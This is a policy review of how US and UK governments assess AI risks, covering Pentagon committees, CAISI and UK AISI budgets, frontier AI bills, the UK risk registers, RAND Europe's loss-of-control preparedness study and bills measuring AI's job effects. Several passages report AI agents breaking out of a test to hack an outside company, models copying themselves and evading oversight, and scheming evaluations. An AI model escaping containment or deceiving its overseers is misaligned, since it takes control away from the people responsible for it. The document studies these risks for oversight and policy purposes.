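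The Pentagon had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026. In early March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the committee had been set up on time, or had met, by June 30. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the committee may be working normally or may not exist.

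The report is due on January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part but may put the rest in a classified annex. A committee that started late and met only as often as the law requires would have held three or four meetings by then. It would have eleven months left to put its findings into practice before Section 1535 expires at the end of 2027, with no further deadline. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress would have to keep pressing for progress through letters and hearings.

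A January 2026 strategy memo gives another reason to doubt that the Pentagon will prioritize the work. In the memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth told his department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. A committee of his subordinates will not easily conclude the opposite.

The same defense bill requires a more practical assessment that could reveal more about the AI the military already uses. Section 1533 created a team to design a standard assessment for the Pentagon's AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then the models in use may have changed several times. Systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are used only by researchers don't count as major, which could exclude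 some of the most powerful experimental ones.

### The AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed something much closer to contingency planning. His amendment to the defense bill for fiscal 2027, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The officer's staff would have to:

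- hold exercises on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis or disrupt existing military plans;
- write response plans that explain how the Pentagon would work with AI developers, the owners of large computing clusters and other officials;
- look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers, personnel and relationships that would prevent it from carrying out those plans.

Within a year, the officer would also have to produce a plan for working the lessons into the military's regular contingency plans. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and the Pentagon would report on the work every year. These requirements address weaknesses in Section 1535, which requires only a single report from busy officials and does not specify who should write it.

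Much of the amendment also has little to do with accidents. It calls for a unit to monitor China's progress, for research on countermeasures, and for a study of whether the Pentagon should develop AGI itself in a secure facility. These provisions could attract members of Congress who care mainly about China. They could also mean that planning for loss of control comes second to competing with China, particularly as the text sets aside no money for either.

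The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so a filed amendment may never get a vote. Negotiators had not released the final defense bill by December 7, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*. Harrigan's initiative was then still a proposal, and the Pentagon had no legal duty to hold the exercises or write the plans.

### CAISI's small budget

CAISI can already test AI models, while the Pentagon's committee is still preparing to write about them. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration kept the center but changed its name and mission, according to MeriTalk. No statute establishes the center, so a future commerce secretary could probably close it without asking Congress.

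For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the White House requested $830 million for NIST, and Congress more than doubled that to $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*. Of that money, the instructions that accompanied the law call for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend only $3 million on the center and still follow the instructions.

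NIST's funding was also less generous than the total suggests, because about $663 million of it was for projects that individual members of Congress had requested, often for institutions in their own states. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials.

| NIST budget | 2025 law | 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill |
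|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| Total without members' projects | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |

For fiscal 2027 the White House again proposed a large cut to NIST, of 54 percent in all or 28 percent excluding projects requested by members of Congress. But it asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. If Congress agreed to both, NIST's other laboratory programs would lose about $132 million. The administration therefore did not oppose all study of AI, since it was willing to pay more for tests while cutting almost everything else at NIST.

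The reasons it gave were mostly commercial and strategic. Gates and Szakal list American "marketplace dominance", the worldwide adoption of American AI and the analysis of Chinese models, but also tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Outside groups used similar language. In April, 26 organizations signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included the software company Workday and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which usually speaks about catastrophe. The letter emphasized competitiveness and public trust. It mentioned "potential risks" in general terms but did not mention catastrophe.

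Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to put CAISI into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The White House had requested $28 million for 2027. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, favored a higher figure but did not want the issue to endanger the bill.

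Members gave the center more work without settling how to pay for it. According to the House Science Committee, they adopted by voice vote an amendment that would have CAISI evaluate trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. This is perhaps the task in the bill that bears most directly on loss of control, because such systems could improve faster than people can check them. CAISI would need expensive experts to do it, and Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on how many it could hire.

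Even if the bill passed, the center would need an appropriation. House appropriators had approved their spending bill 32 to 28 in May, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill on November 12, and its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for CAISI.

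The fiscal year had begun on October 1 without a full budget, so the government was running on a stopgap law that would expire on December 11. Such laws usually hold agencies to roughly the previous year's spending. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's November commentary, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, described the 2027 funding levels as unsettled. Cohen reported on December 7 that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal. CAISI had therefore not received the increase to $28 million more than two months into the fiscal year.

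### What the newest measures would have government assess

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act contains the broadest mandate for assessing AI, but Congress has not passed it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories look after the US nuclear arsenal and are used to handling secrets. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

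Energy Department staff would measure how likely each model was to escape human control, help an adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also look for scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. They would help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent, and would develop options for managing it that could include nationalization. The act comes much closer than Section 1535 to an official study of loss of control, but it is much harder to pass because it also creates a legal barrier to releasing products, which raises all the objections to regulation.

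The senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

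Trump had already ordered a narrower assessment. The White House postponed signing his executive order on advanced AI in May over concern that it could hurt American competitiveness, and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump signed it privately on June 2. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design classified tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The National Security Agency then makes the decision.

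Those tests mainly cover cyber risks, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Agencies may also draw on CAISI's evaluations, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. But developers can decline to hand over a model early, and classification keeps the results from most people who might demand a response.

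The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, leaves most of the risk assessment to the industry. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before anyone has defined adequate controls. The auditors may find serious problems, but they will be working for the companies, under voluntary commitments. Their findings would become part of an official study only if the government obtained them and drew its own conclusions.

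Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how closely officials would examine the companies:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would provide for evaluations without setting binding federal safety standards. Trahan and Obernolte had published an earlier discussion draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).
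- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Officials would have to reach a judgment on every such model, with a company waiting for the answer.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could observe models that the companies had not released, and may never release.

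Evaluators inside a company would have the best chance of seeing a dangerous model early, if the government could hire enough of them. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, much of the work would not begin until mid-2028.

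## United Kingdom risk registers and loss-of-control planning

Britain spends far more than the United States on testing AI models, and it publishes a list of national emergencies with a standard method for scoring them. But ministers keep their scenarios for loss of control over AI in a separate register. An earlier government promised to publish that register in 2024, but there is no sign that anyone has published it. Britain has also paid for a study of how to respond to a loss of control, but has said little about what it would do.

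### How officials score an emergency

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 89 risks, from wildfires to an attack on a NATO ally. Officials choose the risks after consulting government departments, intelligence agencies, academics and industry, and a department or agency is responsible for assessing each one. They want a set varied enough that plans made for these risks will also work for others, not a list of every possible disaster.

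For each risk, the department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks. A chance below 0.2 percent scores 1, 0.2 to 1 percent scores 2, 1 to 5 percent scores 3, 5 to 25 percent scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. The department also scores the impact from 1 to 5 across seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Outside experts then challenge the results. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, assuming that up to half the population falls ill.

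Officials assess accidents using data and models, and attacks by weighing the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. Loss of control over AI does not fit neatly into either category. An AI system that escaped its operators might have no human attacker behind it, but its abilities and tendency to misbehave would matter much as an attacker's capability and intent do.

Experts would also disagree about the score. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Spread evenly over the decade, that is just over 5 percent in five years, which would score 4, the same as a pandemic. Someone who thinks, like Yann LeCun, that the idea is nonsense would presumably choose 1. Even a risk scored 1 could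 still go on the register, since the bottom band exists for very unlikely events.

### What changes when a risk is chronic

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses these risks separately from the National Risk Register, in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which it first published in July 2025. Officials argued that probability estimates work less well for widespread, lasting problems, and that leaving these problems out makes the register easier for emergency planners to use.

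| | Emergency scenario | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Flood, terrorist attack, pandemic | Climate change, antimicrobial resistance, AI |
| Method | A worst-case scenario with scores for likelihood and impact | A review of evidence, workshops about possible futures, and a map of links to other risks |
| Help for planners | The capabilities needed to respond and recover | Examples of ways to reduce the risk, which may not be current policy |
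| Updates | As evidence changes | A new analysis before the end of the Parliament |

A hospital or local emergency planner who looks up AI finds trends but no scenario to rehearse. The four pages on AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* cover biased decisions, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks, bioweapons and a possible arms race, but do not mention loss of control.

Calling AI as a whole a chronic risk is reasonable, but it does not explain why loss of control has no emergency scenario. An AI system that seized control of computers and shut down part of the power grid would be a sudden event requiring an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. The government already treats climate change as a chronic risk while giving floods, droughts and heatwaves their own emergency entries.

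The 2026 edition, published in July, added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water systems and on the police, according to Defence Online (2026). Another new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the worldwide computer outage that a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in July 2024. The additions described in the UK Government's guide do not include loss of control, and AI is still classed as a chronic risk. Each time departments update their assessments, they must now show how chronic risks make emergencies worse. That should cover criminals who use AI to speed up a cyberattack, but whether it covers an AI system that attacks without being told to is less clear.

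General disaster plans do not cover the decisions specific to an AI emergency, although officials could argue that such plans address the consequences many disasters share.

### The unpublished AI risk register

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios for loss of control over AI. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not say whether it would, but noted that AI was already a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had an AI risk register that included such scenarios.

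DSIT's register dates from 2023, when the Conservatives were in government. A new team, the Central AI Risk Function, was to maintain it, find the department responsible for each risk and monitor progress. In February 2024 the technology minister Saqib Bhatti confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024) a commitment to publish the register, and said a call for evidence would begin that spring. When an MP asked how many risks the register contained, DSIT gave no number but repeated that publication would start in the spring.

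Labour won the general election that July. By December, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, was saying only that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" about AI risks (*Artificial Intelligence*, Vallance, 2024), and he did not repeat the promise to publish. The government does not seem to have published any part of the register since.

Ministers have revealed little about the register, but Bhatti said that it gives the likelihood and impact of individual risks, and Jarvis said that it includes loss of control. Unless DSIT made an exception, somebody in government has already estimated how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be. That weakens the argument that nobody can score it. The estimate may be poor, but outside experts can't improve it without seeing it.

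Adding a risk to the register does not oblige anyone to act by a certain date. When an MP asked in 2024 whether DSIT had a deadline for responding to a risk once it had added it, Bhatti replied that the right plan depended on the risk and that other departments would often have to take the lead.

Other parts of government do publish assessments like this. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses much the same method as the National Risk Register, with worst-case scenarios and scores from 1 to 5. It is unclear who now looks after the AI register. Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved UK AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

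### What the government had already paid for

In autumn 2025 a peer asked whether the government had assessed how superintelligent AI could affect national security. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2025) that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that people must take the possibility seriously. She pointed to UK AISI, whose job is to gather evidence on such risks. She did not say whether an assessment existed or mention DSIT's register.

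UK AISI, which has over a hundred technical experts, is a large part of what Britain's spending has produced. One team designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research on making them follow human intentions. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury's list of AI security spending gives neither the institute's total budget nor the number of years the new money covers. Even so, the increase alone is much larger than the $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI in 2026.

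UK AISI cannot require companies to give it access to their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In January 2025 ministers had said they intended to give the institute a basis in law, but they had not published a bill a year later.

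The government had also commissioned a study of the kind of emergency the peer asked about, according to the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house. RAND Europe published the study in July 2025, more than three months before Lloyd's answer.

### RAND Europe's study of an AI emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as an emergency planning problem and looks for weaknesses at each stage of a response: detecting the problem, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it.

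Experts do not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Governments rely largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model without being monitored. Somani and colleagues wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommended better standard tests and more sharing of information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power.

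AI companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation, and there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. An engineer who sees a model copying itself to outside computers might tell a manager, but the government might not find out for days. The study recommended that companies write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. Governments should consider requiring companies to report incidents, and should protect employees who raise the alarm.

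Firewalls and malware detection are essential for containing an AI system but may not be enough, and containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anybody notices. Developers should therefore prepare measures they can use quickly and adapt. Somani and colleagues also called for more research on containment, better protection against theft of models, and structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

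The recommendations divide the work sensibly, since a company can usually disconnect its own model faster than a minister can. They also leave much of the response to private firms, and include compulsory reporting only as something for governments to consider.

The government does not seem to have published a response to the study, so outsiders have to look for other signs of adoption. The clearest are in research. UK AISI's Alignment Project is distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems under control, but the institute was already working on this before the study came out and may have funded the project anyway.

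Emergency planning shows less sign of progress. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered an MP's question about how departments coordinated their preparations for loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) he described UK AISI's research and the Alignment Project but named no plan, exercise or coordinating body, not even the Central AI Risk Function, which the government had set up to coordinate work on AI risks.

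UK AISI worked with RAND Europe and Mila, a Canadian research institute, to develop crisis exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 officials in each country played Cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. British ministers may have taken part in similar exercises in private.

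The government is also preparing to review the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the national framework for responding to emergencies, and has invited views on it (UK Government, 2026). The review could settle who has the power to act in an AI emergency, if ministers include the question.

### A year of questions in Parliament

Pressure on ministers grew in October 2025, when the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Peers quoted him repeatedly in January 2026, and on January 22 one asked what specific mechanisms the government was creating to keep people in control. The minister replied that "progress has never been risk-free" and mentioned the moon landing, Henry Ford and then £500 million of investment in British AI, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial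 Intelligence* (2026).

Four days later a peer proposed an official commission on superintelligence. The model was the philosopher Mary Warnock's study of the ethics of embryo research, which the government requested in 1982, before much of that research was possible. According to the House of Lords record, the minister said that UK AISI was already looking at the science and its implications. But a testing body cannot easily replace a commission like Warnock's, because measuring AI's capabilities does not settle what people should allow it to do.

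On January 26 the minister also explained why the government was not legislating. The reason given was that AI has many uses, so existing regulators should deal with most of it where it is used, such as in a hospital or a bank. This makes sense for a faulty diagnostic tool but works badly for a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has started using it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about it. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment the government had made, whether companies had to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. RAND Europe had recommended considering compulsory reporting more than a year earlier,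 but the committee still had to ask whether reporting was required. Onwurah wanted a reply by September 18 and planned to publish it, but it is unclear whether she got one.

Four days after her letter, the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign group ControlAI published their letter. The government said the bill was not the right approach. MPs were due to debate it on November 13, but a backbench bill rarely becomes law without government support.

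The government's main argument against acting alone is that other countries would continue developing AI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said of AI risks in September that "no country can tackle them alone", and Narayan has said that openly distributed models make isolation impossible. Sobel partly agrees, acknowledging in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself. But this argument is a reason to plan for an emergency, because if Britain cannot stop a dangerous system from being built abroad, it needs to know how to respond when one causes harm at home.

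Sobel had also tried something more practical, a "kill-switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI. He was still urging the House of Lords to take it up in the autumn.

In September, Parliament's joint committee on human rights also called for a comprehensive AI law, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). The Welsh MP Ben Lake planned to demand binding rules in a Commons debate in October, as Mansfield reports in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026).

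AI gained status in government. Burnham gave Narayan a seat at Cabinet, which he said had raised the level of discussion about AI, and planned to make AI a focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Meanwhile, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

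### Why the government has not published a scenario

Ministers have given part of the explanation. They consider AI a chronic risk and think superintelligence is too uncertain. Uncertainty cannot be the whole reason, because the National Risk Register has an entry for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, although officials can draw on evidence from past pandemics.

The other explanations are inferences, because no minister has offered them. Officials may fear giving attackers ideas or causing alarm. They may also want to avoid a dispute with AI companies, since UK AISI relies on those companies for access to models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting a new government biosecurity lab with up to £200 million in AI credits. Or the promise to publish may have been forgotten after a change of ruling party, a change of prime minister and the abolition of the department that made it.

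Fear of commitment seems to fit the evidence best. An emergency scenario has to list the capabilities needed for a response, so publishing one would show which of them the government lacks, and opponents would ask why it had not passed the AI law that Labour promised in 2024. Research does not oblige the government to fill those gaps. This resembles what Rayner called uncomfortable knowledge, although officials here have paid for the knowledge and kept only some of it private.

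The government has also published AI scenarios, including dangerous ones, when they did not commit it to anything. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) carries the notice "This is not a statement of policy". Its five scenarios range from slow progress to an AI takeoff with "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

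The classified National Security Risk Assessment may contain a loss-of-control scenario and a serious plan for responding to it. The government acknowledges that it leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public register. But it publishes brief versions of other sensitive scenarios. The 2025 register, for example, covers a cyberattack on a civil nuclear site in one page.

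## Official measurement of AI's effect on jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) can usually show that jobs in an occupation are disappearing, but not whether AI is the reason. This gap exists even though AI's effect on work should be one of the easier subjects for governments to study, since they have counted jobs for generations, whereas loss of control has no past cases to count. Senators from both parties have written bills to fill the gap, but the most detailed was still in committee in August 2026.

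### What job statistics miss

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers. Ten leave every year, and the company replaces them. Then it buys an AI system that drafts decisions on claims, and it stops hiring. Three years later it has 70 handlers and has laid no one off. The 30 people it would have hired are working elsewhere or looking for work, and no statistic connects them to the insurer.

The work of the remaining 70 claims handlers has changed too. They now spend much of the day checking the software's drafts, but federal statistics still count them as claims handlers. Carol O. Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers* (2026) that an occupation can look stable long after AI has altered its tasks. The government updates its list of occupations only once every several years.

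Layoffs are easier to see, but their causes are open to argument. A company that wants to impress investors can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity can leave AI out. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI in 22 to 23 percent of the layoffs they announced in roughly the first half of 2026. Rogers warned against reading too much into this, because the cuts were concentrated in a few large technology firms that were also spending heavily on AI infrastructure. If one of these firms lays off staff to pay for data centers, AI is in a sense the cause, even though no software has taken over their work.

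Researchers can also compare occupations that AI could affect heavily with others. In Indiana, job postings fell 41 percent from 2022 in the more exposed occupations and 35 percent in the less exposed ones. The more exposed group therefore had about 9 percent fewer postings than if it had declined at the same rate as the other group. But advertised pay rose 16 percent in the more exposed group and 11 percent in the less exposed one. Rogers thinks this looks more like a change in the price of different skills than mass job elimination.

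Young workers are the most disputed case. In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Will Rinehart accepted that employment had declined among early-career workers in AI-exposed occupations while holding steady among older workers. He thought one likely explanation was that AI had changed how people apply for jobs, making it harder for inexperienced applicants to stand out. That would still be an effect of AI, but retraining people whose jobs AI had replaced would not reverse the decline.

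### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

Senator Jim Banks, who also pressed the Pentagon about its AI Futures committee, introduced the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in December 2025. Its original cosponsors were Democrats Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper and Republican Jon Husted.

The Census Bureau and BLS would add or improve AI questions in five existing surveys. The questions would cover how intensively people use AI, which tasks it affects, and whether it changes the amount or quality of their work. The Census Bureau already asks firms about AI, and in February 2026 nearly 20 percent reported using it in the previous two weeks. That figure doesn't distinguish between a firm that drafted one email with a chatbot and a firm that automated its call center.

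The bill would give the Labor Department 90 days to set up a research hub that analyzes AI's effects on workers and plans for several scenarios, from small effects to large ones. This is the part of the bill closest to a contingency plan. The hub's mandate would end after four years.

The department could employ up to 20 specialists at a time outside the normal hiring rules, each for two years, with a possible extension of up to two more. Their total pay could not exceed the vice president's, which is much less than AI companies offer.

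The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a prize competition for task benchmarks, which test how well AI can do particular kinds of work. The organizers would have to try to avoid two common faults: questions that leak into a model's training data, and tests so easy that new models soon get everything right.

The bill would have BLS invite AI developers and the companies using their products to share anonymized data. To reassure them, the bill bars the government from using the data for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases.

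Federal law already requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Under the proposed rule, if AI was a "substantial factor", the notice would also have to describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses it caused and list any attempts to retrain people. The rule would not cover companies that stop hiring without laying anyone off, or most layoffs of fewer than 50 people.

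The department would forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead in at least 15 occupations. Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the true number should fall inside it about 60 percent of the time. The department would later have to score its forecasts by a method that rewards honest ranges. One standard method adds the width of the range to five times the distance by which the true number fell outside it, and lower scores are better. If forecasters predict 90,000 to 110,000 paralegals and there turn out to be 80,000, they score 20,000 + 5 × 10,000 = 70,000. A less confident forecast of 75,000 to 115,000 would score only 40,000, the width of its range. Few official studies of AI risk include any such test of their accuracy.

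The bill authorizes $53.5 million over five years, unevenly spread.

| Provision | New money authorized, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|
| Occupational forecasts | $18 million |
| Task benchmarks | $7 million |
| Voluntary company data | $7 million |
| Expert hiring | $6 million |
| Public forecasting competition | $6 million |
| Consultation and workshops | $2 million |
| Data standards, help for states and other studies | $7.5 million |
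| Survey questions, research hub, layoff disclosure | None |

The total is $10.7 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Rogers doubted that the forecasting money would be enough to speed up BLS's work much, and urged senators to treat it as a minimum. The hub could draw on existing funds for job training or for BLS itself, so its research could compete for money with the programs it was supposed to improve.

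### Voluntary and compulsory reporting

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. Reports would be due within 30 days of the quarter's end, and the department would decide which privately held companies also had to file them.

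Companies would also have to count posts they decided not to refill because of AI, which would include the insurer's 30 missing jobs. But the bill covers only posts that somebody held in the previous quarter. A fast-growing company that would have created 500 jobs without AI, but created none, would have nothing to report. The bill also sets no penalty for failing to report and authorizes no money for processing the results.

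The reports would take real work because a personnel manager would have to decide every three months whether each departure and vacancy was "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define. Rogers saw the same problem in the PREPARE Act's layoff notices, where an employer only has to make a good-faith estimate. There is no agreed way to connect a business decision to a particular piece of automation, so two companies could describe identical layoffs differently and both comply. Rogers wanted the Labor Department to tie the answers to standard lists of occupations and tasks.

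Making reports voluntary reduces the burden but can distort the results. Suppose AI has cut jobs at 200 out of 1,000 companies. If 10 percent of those companies share their data and 40 percent of the others do, the government hears from 20 companies with cuts and 320 without. It would conclude that AI had cut jobs at about 6 percent of companies, when the true figure is 20 percent. Rogers recommended checking voluntary data against the wage records that every state already collects for unemployment insurance.

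Warner has since tried the voluntary approach as well. In April 2026 he and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a U.S. Senate bill that would let companies choose whether to report. Those that did would remove personal details and combine their figures before submitting them, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviewed six earlier bills, including PREPARE and Hawley–Warner. All were introduced in the year to March 15, 2026, mainly to collect data or support training. Another of the six, the Workforce of the Future Act, would have the Labor, Commerce and Education departments send interim and final reports on AI to the U.S. Senate and House. GovAI questioned whether anyone could reliably attribute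 layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs. It also wanted Congress to plan for drastic changes to the labor market from AI, which training grants and employer tax credits might be too slow to address.

### Agreement at the July hearing

Banks and Hickenlooper, the senior Republican and Democrat on a Senate employment subcommittee, held a hearing on the PREPARE Act on July 29, 2026. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that witnesses wanted better data but mostly played down the risk of mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce investment group in Indianapolis, said AI was "reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing". He was more worried that AI would remove the early jobs in which people learn a trade.

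Liya Palagashvili, of the free-market Mercatus Center, said early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI, and some of the slowdown in hiring young people may have started before the main generative AI models came out. She suggested linking firms' survey answers about AI to data on their hiring and wages, so researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Managers would not have to guess at causes, but firms that adopt AI early probably differ from the rest in other ways.

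Hawley had supported better data for nearly the opposite reason. In a statement from the Office of Senator Warner (2025), he cited projections that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Banks had a third reason. In the bill's launch announcement in FedScoop, he said American workers needed the right skills "to stay ahead of China". A senator who expects disaster and a witness who expects a mild adjustment can both support a survey because each can expect the results to prove them right. They don't have to agree in advance on what the government should do about the results.

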